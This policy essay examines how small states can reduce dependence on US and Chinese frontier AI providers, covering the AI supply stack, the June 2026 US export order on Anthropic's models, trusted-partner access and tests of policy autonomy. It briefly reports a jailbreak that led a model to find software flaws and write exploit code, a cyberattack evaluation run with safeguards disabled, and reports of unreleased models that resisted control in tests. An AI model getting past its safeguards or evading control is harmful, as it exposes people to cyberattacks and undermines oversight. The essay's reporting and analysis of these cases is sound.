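# How small states can reduce dependence on foreign frontier AI providers

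## Frontier AI, small states and the layers of an AI system

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They answer questions, translate, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer, and public offices use them for much the same work as private offices do. As of December 2026, three American companies make the strongest models on public sale: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). Chinese companies are some months behind. A frontier provider is a company that makes frontier models and sells access to them. A producer state is a state that hosts such companies and can restrict them by law, in practice the United States or China.

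Most other countries are customers. This is usually a good bargain for a small country, which can subscribe to systems it could never build. But access can be cut off. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank, describes how a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users in June 2026. Many governments were already funding "sovereign AI", a loose label for state-backed projects in computing, models or data. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, lists 184 of them. An AI service has more parts than its users see, and which part a project replaces determines whether it reduces a country's dependence.

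### One request from a tax office

Suppose an official in a small country's tax office has a four-page letter from a taxpayer who disputes a penalty. She wants a summary and a draft reply, so she pastes the letter into an assistant that the office bought from a local software firm. The firm wrote the application, which includes the window on her screen, the login, a reply template and rules about who may open whose file, but it did not make the AI behind it.

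When she presses the button, the application expands the text she pasted into a much longer one. It adds standing instructions about language and tone, and fetches the taxpayer's record and the relevant paragraphs of the tax code from the office's own database. The state itself supplies these data. The application then sends all of this abroad through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers use a model that stays on the computers of its provider or a cloud company. The provider first checks which account the request comes from.

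Those computers often belong to someone other than the model's maker. Cloud companies rent out computing, storage and networking, and some frontier providers are their customers. OpenAI's computing comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public data on the industry. So the tax office has a contract with a software firm, which has a contract with a model provider, which has a contract with a cloud company that the tax office may never have dealt with. Most middle-sized countries also run their ordinary government and business software on American clouds, a dependence that Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes as almost total.

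The cloud runs in data centres, buildings full of servers with heavy power and cooling equipment. The United States has 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI. Data centres also house the accelerators, chips built for AI computation, which are usually GPUs. Stanford HAI estimates that chips from the American company Nvidia provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. A single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it.

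The model runs on these chips. It breaks the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates which token should come next. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation, several hundred times for a one-page letter. The reply travels back through the same API to the application, where the official corrects two sentences and sends the letter. The whole trip takes perhaps half a minute and uses six layers: chips, data centre, cloud, model, application and data.

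The six-layer list is a simplification. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer one that runs from minerals and energy to talent and governance. One company can also own several layers. Google designs accelerators, runs data centres and a cloud, makes Gemini and sells office applications that include it, so a government that buys all of these depends on one company for five layers. The tax office in the example instead depends on a long chain of suppliers, any of which can interrupt the service, but it has direct contact only with the nearest one.

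### Weights, and what their holder can do

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces from a given text. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds in an enormous quantity of text, the model predicts each next token, and a program adjusts the weights slightly after every batch to improve the predictions. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The weights stay fixed during inference, so the tax official's letter does not change the model, though the provider may keep a copy of the letter and train on it later if the contract allows.

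Training and running a model need computing on very different scales. A.X K1, a Korean model from a consortium under the telecoms company SK Telecom, is a useful example because its makers disclosed the details, which CNAS reproduces. It has 519 billion weights. The main phase of training processed some 10 trillion tokens and ran for about 73 days on a cluster of Nvidia H200 accelerators that grew from 1,024 to 1,536 chips. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 519 gigabytes. An H200 holds about 140, so four chips can load one copy, with a little room left for the text it is processing. Only 33 billion of the weights are used to produce any one token, which keeps the calculation fast, but all of them have to be in memory. A ministry could keep such a machine on its own premises. Serving a whole civil service at peak times would take many more copies, and inference costs continue for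 as long as people use the model, whereas training is paid for once.

Whoever has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access through the API. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download and run under a licence that may set conditions. A.X K1, for example, has a licence that permits commercial use and changes. Once the tax office has a copy on its own servers, it doesn't need a provider to approve its requests. But it does need chips, electricity and staff who can keep the model running, including at weekends. Many developers of open-weight models don't publish the training data, so the office may also learn less about the model than the word "open" suggests.

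A developer who has a model's weights can also continue training it. The existing model is then called the base model, and the further training, on a much smaller set of data for a particular language or task, is called fine-tuning. A tax office might fine-tune a model on 20,000 old letters and the replies that its lawyers approved. Some providers also sell fine-tuning of closed models, but the provider keeps the fine-tuned model and customers use it through the API. Most governments that want their own model start from a base model. Among the 25 national projects in the CNAS index that disclose a base, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. The next most common bases come from Mistral (France), Google (US) and Alibaba (China).

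That ranking probably reflects the time when many of the projects began. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, with Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models in the lead. Mistral is the main European developer. In the United States, Meta, Google and Amazon also release model weights, but the strongest US models remain closed.

### Small states and middle powers

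The usual population limit for a small state is 10 million. It comes from the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde founded in 1992 and that now has 108 members, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Small States*. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) points out that 10 million was the original limit for joining and that some members have since grown past it. Zambia, whose ambassador in Geneva was among the Forum's guests in Singapore in April 2026, has roughly 20 million people. Here, a small state is one with fewer than 10 million people today.

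Even with that limit, the group's populations vary greatly. At one end is an island state of 60,000 people, about the size of Dominica. Estonia has 1.3 million and Switzerland 9 million. Suppose each government collected ten dollars per inhabitant and spent it all on accelerators. These cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). The calculation below assumes 30,000 dollars each and leaves out buildings, power and staff.

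| State | People | Ten dollars a head | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island state | 60,000 | $0.6 million | 20 |
| Estonia | 1.3 million | $13 million | about 430 |
| Switzerland | 9 million | $90 million | 3,000 |

The island's 20 chips could run a few copies of a large open-weight model, but its budget would cover nothing more. Estonia could run a national service but would have far less computing power than the cluster that trained A.X K1. Switzerland could buy that cluster and have money left over. All three would still have a tiny share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the total as equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, of which 3,000 would be 0.015 percent.

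Small states differ in more than money. Estonia has spent decades putting its public services online, so its agencies hold records in a form that software can use, and RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, credits it with real influence on how Europe uses AI in public services. Switzerland has large technical universities and a national model, Apertus. The island's tax office may have one person to look after all its computers and printers, so advice that suits Switzerland can be useless there. Singapore, with about 6 million people, has more money than most, but Chatham House reports that it still works with Amazon's cloud company to spread AI among its businesses.

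A middle power is a larger or richer state that has influence but no frontier provider of its own. Canada, Japan and South Korea are standard examples. Unlike most small states, middle powers often make something the producer states need. South Korean firms lead in the fast memory that accelerators require. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the circuits of advanced chips, and the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge counts those machines among the strongest sources of leverage that any middle power has.

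Researchers disagree about how to classify Europe. Tanner and colleagues place the European Union beside the United States and China as a broad leader, because at least one member state leads in every layer they list except computing hardware. The later Brookings paper treats Europe as a middle power. The second view fits frontier models better, because Dutch lithography and Irish regulation do not give a Finnish ministry a model to run. The Union's best-known model company, Mistral, also relies increasingly on Nvidia hardware and on Microsoft as a financier and customer.

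### Where the computing and the models are

About 90 percent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI is in the United States and China, according to CNAS. The figure comes from Epoch AI's survey of large GPU clusters as of May 2025, which put about three-quarters of their performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. *Geopolitics of AI* gives a somewhat lower estimate from October 2026, when Epoch AI used customs records to trace where AI chips had gone since 2022. It puts 72 percent of the computing power in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Because the methods differ, the drop from 90 to 82 percent is poor evidence that computing power is spreading to other countries. By either estimate, the other 190 or so countries share between a tenth and a fifth of the total.

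Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. An accelerator that Microsoft installs in Sweden counts toward Sweden's share by location and Microsoft's share by ownership.

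Models are similarly concentrated. Companies in the United States and China made virtually all the top-ranked models on LMArena when CNAS consulted it in July 2026. LMArena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports 59 "notable" models from the United States and 35 from China in 2025, using a wider category that Epoch AI maintains. South Korea had eight, and Brookings adds that the Korean models are not on a par with the best American and Chinese ones. The best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). A small state therefore has a real choice of supplier, but only between two countries, each with its own export laws and disputes.

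### Headquarters and territory

National shares of this kind don't distinguish between being home to a company and being the place where the work happens, a difference that matters a good deal to governments. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the two. It divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, including helium, chip design and data centre capacity, and records which elements each of 47 countries and territories takes part in. A country has a headquarters-linked position in an element if a firm based there supplies it, wherever production takes place, and a territorial position if a business mines, makes or delivers it there, whoever owns that business.

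Switzerland has nine positions through its companies and one through activity on its territory. Vietnam has one through its companies and four through activity on its territory, including semiconductor assembly and testing. The Swiss government can summon the directors of nine kinds of supplier, but most of the factories are abroad, where other governments inspect them. Vietnam can inspect the plants on its territory, but a head office elsewhere probably decides what they make and for whom. Liu and Turobov say explicitly that neither kind of connection gives a government control by itself.

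The count gives every position the same weight. Several firms that supply the same element count as one position, and so does a single firm with no competitors. ASML's machines and a packaging plant that a customer could replace within a year would each add one to a country's total. The count is therefore more useful for identifying positions to examine than for measuring power.

The list is also a useful check on national strategies. Liu and Turobov compared its 137 elements with 117 policy documents and found that about a third of all references to particular elements concerned four of them: public subsidy, standards and governance bodies, rules on hosting and data, and national datasets. A government can announce all four on its own authority. A third of the elements did not come up at all. Much of the equipment needed to produce the reply to the tax official's letter, including packaging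 and networking hardware, is in the neglected part of the list.

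## How foreign companies and governments can withdraw access

A government depends on a foreign AI provider to the extent that people abroad can change or end a service its offices use. This is different from simply importing a lot. *AI and sovereignty* (Allas, 2026) gives the example of Britain's F-35 fighters. Britain owns the aircraft, so if Washington withheld updates and support, the fleet would lose capability gradually. A tax office that sends letters to a model through an API owns nothing comparable, and it cannot stockpile the model's answers in case it loses access.

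### Five kinds of exposure

A cutoff is the most visible way to withdraw access. The provider closes the account, or its government orders it to, and the service stops. Conditions on access are milder. The service continues, but only for approved organisations, for certain purposes or in return for something. A government that must stay on good terms with Washington to remain on an approved list has lost some freedom, even if its service never stops.

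Surveillance is possible without any interruption to the service. When a tax official uses a foreign provider's model to work on a taxpayer's record, the provider receives that record. When Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate misuse, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A government can try to obtain through its courts any data that a company under its jurisdiction keeps.

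Providers also set prices and decide which versions stay on sale. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as the company's earlier Opus 4.8, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. With a 10,000-token request and a 1,000-token reply, the tax official's letter would cost 15 cents on the new model and 7.5 cents on the old one. A government that sends ten million such requests a year would pay an extra $750,000 for the new model, and it can stay on the cheaper one only as long as the provider keeps it running.

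Finally, a provider may never sell a model. Its customers then lose no service, but they fall behind whoever can use it.

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 paper by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, sets out a well-known theory of cutoff and surveillance. It argues that global networks such as finance and the internet tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub everyone else already uses. A state with legal power over a hub can deny others the use of it (the "chokepoint effect") and collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). The paper's main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American pressure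 and a European Union regulation.

The theory requires that users find the hub hard to avoid and that the state have laws and agencies that can reach it. By 2026, frontier AI clearly came close to meeting the first condition, with a handful of providers in two countries. Until June of that year, nobody knew whether the United States could meet the second for a model that foreigners only use. Cutting off a customer also limits surveillance, because the customer stops sending requests that could be read.

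### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. eWeek reported that Glasswing had just grown to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries.

On Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company immediately needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026).

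One reason for the order was that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. An administration official also told reporters that the model had to stay locked down until the US government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Anthropic disputed the danger, writing in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, foreign users could get this capability from other models despite the order.

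The order covered foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Providers check accounts, which don't establish the nationality of the people using them. An American company may employ a Canadian engineer, and a Canadian company may have an office in Texas. Anthropic's other models remained available.

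Customers who had bought Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud also lost access, so a ministry could have been cut off without having a contract with Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey, note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. A commenter on Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026) complained that Canadians could no longer use the models while the chips behind them could still reach China through loopholes.

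Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted Mythos 5 for organisations listed in its Annex A, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so an Estonian engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 again, but the Estonian government could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

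Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, though cloud customers had to wait longer. Anthropic had trained a new classifier for it, a smaller AI system that checks requests. The classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases, but it also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Blocked requests went to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, computing power for government tests, and advance copies of its reports on threats. Anthropic's account of how the dispute ended mentions American agencies and companies but no foreign government.

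Only US organisations regained access to Mythos 5. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reports that in early July, just before the summit, European governments were still pressing for access to the Mythos models. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could benefit from every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first, but allies can't do that without access to those capabilities.

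### Control over the use of a running model

Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the June order as the first American export control to cover an AI model. Earlier American export controls on AI applied to chips.

The nearest precedent, the AI Diffusion Rule, never took effect. The Biden administration's Commerce Department issued it in January 2025. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Companies with headquarters in 18 allied countries were exempt. These countries included Ireland, Norway and New Zealand, but not Estonia, Switzerland or Singapore. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

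Even if it had been in force, the Diffusion Rule would have restricted less than Lutnick's letter did. Anthropic would have needed a licence to give Fable 5's weights to an Estonian company, which could then have run the model without supervision. It would not have needed one to let an Estonian use the model through the API, because the user would have received only text. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, pointed out before the June order that the debate over weights had largely overlooked model outputs.

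Lawyers doubt that export law covers remote use of an AI model. The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export". An essay in the Harvard Law Review suggests that answering a question typed into Fable 5 is not such a release, because the Commerce Department has traditionally used the term for the transfer of something like source code and wrote in 2016 that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release. The law firm Mayer Brown adds, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that the whole cloud industry relies on opinions the department issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Under those opinions, remote use of software is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred. Lutnick acted as though he already had the power over remote access that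 a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given the department.

He based the order on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever the country or purpose. An Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

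None of this helps a small state much, because the letter worked within hours and a court case takes months. Foreign governments also had no draft to comment on, since it was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Even if a court eventually ruled against the department, Congress could still pass the bill.

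### The list of trusted partners

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary procedure. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency would devise a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer whose model exceeded a threshold could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" received it. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), warned that companies could still come to feel bound to follow the procedure.

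On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a broad launch but restricted it at the government's request. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). The administration cleared the broad launch in July. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was by then deciding which companies received the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that it approves releases.

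The administration completed the framework in August and kept it private. People who attended the briefings told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and leaves out open models (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). They could not tell whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). American companies were also struggling to find out how to join, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

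Later in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic's newest restricted model, Mythos 5.1, was then available only to a set of US organisations, though the company wrote that it was working with the government to extend access to international partners.

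Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes the administration on many other issues, regards all this as de facto licensing. He argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the June export controls changed the meaning of "voluntary". A company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will probably grant the next request. The opposing view is that a request is not a licence and that a company could still refuse. OpenAI's conduct in June supports Conner's view, although one or two cases are thin evidence for a system. In October, his *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unanswered whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

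For a foreign ministry, the lack of a published rule matters more than the measure's legal label. Even a strict licensing rule, if published, would give Estonia criteria to meet and an office to contact. The Diffusion Rule at least listed the 18 countries it favoured.

### Models that stay inside the company

In all these cases, customers could see what they were missing, but that may change. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and that the companies had struggled to control in tests. They said staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

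Neither company announced such a policy. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. But results already show a clear difference between internal and public models. One of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

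Public rankings may show Chinese models a few percent behind American ones, but they leave out the models that American companies keep to themselves. A small state with its own chips, a good open-weight model and excellent engineers could therefore be much further from the frontier than the rankings suggest. Contracts offer little protection, because they do not oblige a provider to supply models it never offered. Some of the people Mills interviewed foresee a compromise in which the companies keep their strongest models and sell finished products for business, science or mathematics. Foreign customers would then get the results of frontier AI but could not query the models freely.

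*America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence*, an article in the student-run *Chicago Policy Review*, calls the likely outcome "stratified interdependence". American companies would keep selling less advanced models widely but would limit access to the most advanced ones, on terms that vary by partner. Events since June fit that forecast well, since Fable 5 became available worldwide again but Mythos did not.

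### How much should a small state worry?

The argument for worry has four premises:

1. The foreign service matters to the state that uses it.
2. Someone abroad can withdraw it.
3. No adequate substitute is ready when that happens.
4. A producer state would in fact withdraw it.

If all four are true, a small state should spend something now to reduce its exposure. How much depends on how far each is true, and for which services.

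The June outage is weak evidence for the first premise. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was withdrawn, and few offices could have rebuilt their work around it by then. An agency that had used one model for two years, and had cut staff because of it, would struggle much more. The newest models matter most in cyber defence, because an attacker with a better model may find a flaw before the defender does. Axios reported in June that the loss of the two models had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski, however, consider the exposure a future risk, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems. They expect it to grow as models improve.

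The June outage showed that the US government can cut off foreign customers' access to frontier AI. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, which is a good reason to expect modest harm from a similar event. The outage was short because Anthropic satisfied the US government, and foreign customers could do nothing to speed that up. On 1 July, foreign members of Glasswing still had no date for the return of Mythos 5.

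Allas, an economist, challenges the third premise. She argues that countries usually have more alternatives than they think, and cites a McKinsey Global Institute finding that other supplier countries exist in three-quarters of concentrated trade. She distinguishes four kinds of alternative. A buyer can turn to a near-substitute, as a baker would use synthetic vanillin if Madagascar stopped selling vanilla. A producer can get the same output by another method. People can go back to older technology, such as paper maps. Or a country can rebuild the capability from scratch, at great cost and over many years.

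The tax office has all four options. In June it could have switched to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic never turned off, or to another provider's model. If it had prepared, it could have run an open-weight model on its own servers. The official could also have written the letter herself, as she did a few years ago. The fourth option, a national model, would be slow and expensive. For this kind of work, the third premise is false, provided the office has kept its records and templates in a form that another model can use.

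The premise holds up better in two situations. The first is an order that covers many models at once. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were available as substitutes for Fable 5 in June only because Lutnick had named just two models, and he could have written to the companies behind both substitutes the same afternoon. Vanilla growers in different countries are not all subject to one government in this way. Lutnick has no direct authority over Chinese open-weight models, although Woodward and Rogoyski consider that hedge more exposed to politics than people commonly assume.

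Losing access also hurts in work where the next-best model is much worse. Woodward and Rogoyski report a July 2026 study in which British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3, then the newest Chinese open-weight model, reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get that performance. Still, a cyber agency that had to replace a Mythos-class model with Kimi K3 would lose considerable capability.

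The fourth premise is that providers want foreign revenue and the United States wants the world to buy American AI. RANE warned in June that the restrictions could hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals, and an administration official told Axios that Trump did not want to hurt the industry. These interests probably help explain why Fable 5, the mass-market product, came back so quickly. But they didn't prevent the order, which stopped Anthropic's sales of the model at home as well as abroad. A provider's wish to keep its customers protects them only when the provider is the one deciding whether to withdraw access.

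Some observers think the order was retaliation in a long quarrel between the administration and Anthropic. An article in War on the Rocks, a security policy magazine, mentions the theory without relying on it. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that retaliation was not the whole explanation, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel. Customers of other providers therefore have reason to worry too. None of these measures singled out a small state, however. Foreign customers lost access because Washington was worried about jailbreaks and its own defences, not because it wanted concessions from countries such as Estonia or Singapore. On this record, small states have much more reason to fear being caught in someone else's dispute than being blackmailed, although the same powers could be used for blackmail.

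Allas suggests treating sovereignty as insurance, with a premium that depends on how much damage a loss of access would do and how likely it is. Suppose that 200 officials at the tax office each lose an hour a day when the assistant fails, and that an hour of their time costs 40 dollars. An outage like June's, which lasted 12 working days, would cost 96,000 dollars. If one happened every five years, protection would be worth about 19,000 dollars a year, less than the price of one accelerator. Now suppose that a political dispute cut off every American model for a year of 230 working days. The loss would be 1.84 million dollars, and at odds of one in 20 each year, protection would be worth 92,000 dollars a year, almost five times as much. So far, there has been one outage like June's and no year-long cutoff.

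A cyber agency would have to include the cost of a successful attack in the same calculation, and could justify far more spending. Allas adds that, unlike ordinary insurance, spending on domestic skills brings some return even if access is never cut off.

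## What policy autonomy over AI means and how to test for it

Before a government pays for this kind of insurance, it has to decide what it wants to protect. Most governments call what they want to protect "AI sovereignty". The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that in politics sovereignty means supreme authority within a territory. Applied to AI, the word has at least four meanings, and a project that succeeds under one can fail under another.

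### Four definitions of AI sovereignty

The most demanding definition equates sovereignty over AI with self-sufficiency, so a state is sovereign to the extent that it makes and owns the chips, data centres, models and everything else it uses. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) points out that only the United States and China can even attempt this, and calls every other state's position the "N-2 problem", where N is the number of states in the world. Even these two fall short, since the United States imports minerals for its chips and China relies on American semiconductor technology (Singh and Sengupta, 2025, *Sovereign AI*). By this standard Estonia is hardly more sovereign than Dominica, so the definition doesn't help either of them choose among the policies it could afford.

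Tanner and colleagues describe AI sovereignty more loosely, as a range of strategies that increase a country's capacity to decide independently how it deploys and uses critical AI. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines it as a state's capacity to "act deliberately and make independent decisions" about AI systems. A state can buy all its AI abroad and still meet these definitions. But "independent" is hard to apply when a state has few options. A ministry that picks one of two American models because no others handle its language has made a decision with little independence.

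*Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, defines sovereignty as the capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. Agency means being able to make choices that matter, such as switching providers, imposing conditions or adapting a system to a local language, while still depending on others. Interoperability means that systems share standards, so data and applications can move between suppliers. Openness lets others reuse and alter code and models. Belli concedes that interoperability is useless without an alternative to connect to, and that a state remains passively dependent if it uses open technology but has no people who can audit or change it.

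The narrowest definition is optionality, the power to switch providers. Donahoe's *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards* describes the goal as the ability to choose, adapt and exit. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) similarly refers to a capacity to choose dependencies and reconfigure them if necessary. This definition does not depend on who makes the technology, and it is the easiest to check because a government can find out what a switch would cost.

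Malaysia's policy rates very differently under these definitions. According to Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, the country hosts data centres of both Amazon and Alibaba and has resisted American and Chinese pressure to pick one side. Under the self-sufficiency definition, Malaysia has gained almost nothing, because foreign companies supply the clouds. Under the optionality definition, the policy is a success, because work could move to Alibaba if Washington cut off access to Amazon. The result is mixed under the decision-based definition. Malaysia made its own choice, but two foreign governments may now be able to reach data on its soil, because American law can compel Amazon to disclose data it controls anywhere and Chinese law obliges Alibaba to cooperate with state intelligence. Under Belli's definition, the result would depend on whether an application built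 for one cloud also runs on the other. The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which is also called a sovereignty policy, takes nearly the opposite approach. It would keep foreign providers out of sensitive work, which would mean higher costs and weaker services for a while.

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, has a framework that describes such differences by why a state wants sovereign AI and which layers it builds or buys. The possible motives are national interest (security and growth), technological sovereignty (control of data and less reliance on foreign suppliers) and soft power. In this framework, Singapore's main motive is soft power. It develops language models for Southeast Asia, including the SEA-LION family, and uses both American and Chinese clouds. CSET calls such mixtures "partial sovereignty" and considers them normal. The framework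 describes a strategy well, but it does not show whether Singapore could keep a service running, or change it, against a supplier's wishes.

### Policy autonomy and its neighbours

Policy autonomy is a government's ability to decide how people and offices on its territory use AI, and to put that decision into effect. The second requirement extends the decision-based definition, because a government can have the right to decide without the means to carry out its decision.

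In 1999 the political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished authority, the right to make rules, from control, the ability to get results. Huynh illustrates the distinction with the nineteenth-century Ottoman Empire, whose sultans were its lawful rulers although foreign creditors controlled its customs revenue. He also applies it to India, which in February 2026 required large platforms to run automated tools that catch child sexual abuse material. In July the BBC reported that Instagram had allegedly carried paid advertisements leading to such material. The government ordered Instagram's owner, Meta, to disable the content within a day of the report. India had the authority to demand the tools, but Meta built and ran them. Formal legal authority is therefore only part of policy autonomy.

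Self-sufficiency is also different from policy autonomy. A country could make its own model through a single favoured company that refuses to show the ministry anything, which would prevent foreign interference but leave the ministry with no influence over the model either. A government can also have good control over an imported system, which is why the Bennett School (2025) considers who controls the technology more important than where it comes from.

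Some scholars consider resilience, the ability to withstand a shock, a more realistic goal than sovereignty. The tax office is resilient if its staff can go back to writing letters themselves when the AI assistant fails. But this resilience gives the office no say over what the assistant tells taxpayers when it is working.

Data location is the easiest of these to mistake for control. Singh and Sengupta note that a law can keep data inside a country without stopping a foreign company from accessing and managing it. People can make the same mistake about whole data centres. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* recounts that in February 2026 the White House science official Michael Kratsios told governments that American technology could give them sovereign infrastructure, data, models and policies "within your borders, under your control". Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S.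 AI Statecraft* (2026) replies that the buyers would set the configuration and the rules, but the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud would remain American-made or American-controlled.

### The five tests

Five questions, drawn from these definitions, show how much policy autonomy a government has over a particular AI system:

1. Continuity: does the system keep running if a foreign party withdraws?
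2. Inspection: can the state examine it?
3. Modification: can the state change its behaviour?
4. Rule-making: can the state impose its own rules on it and enforce them?
5. Exit: can the state replace it at a bearable cost?

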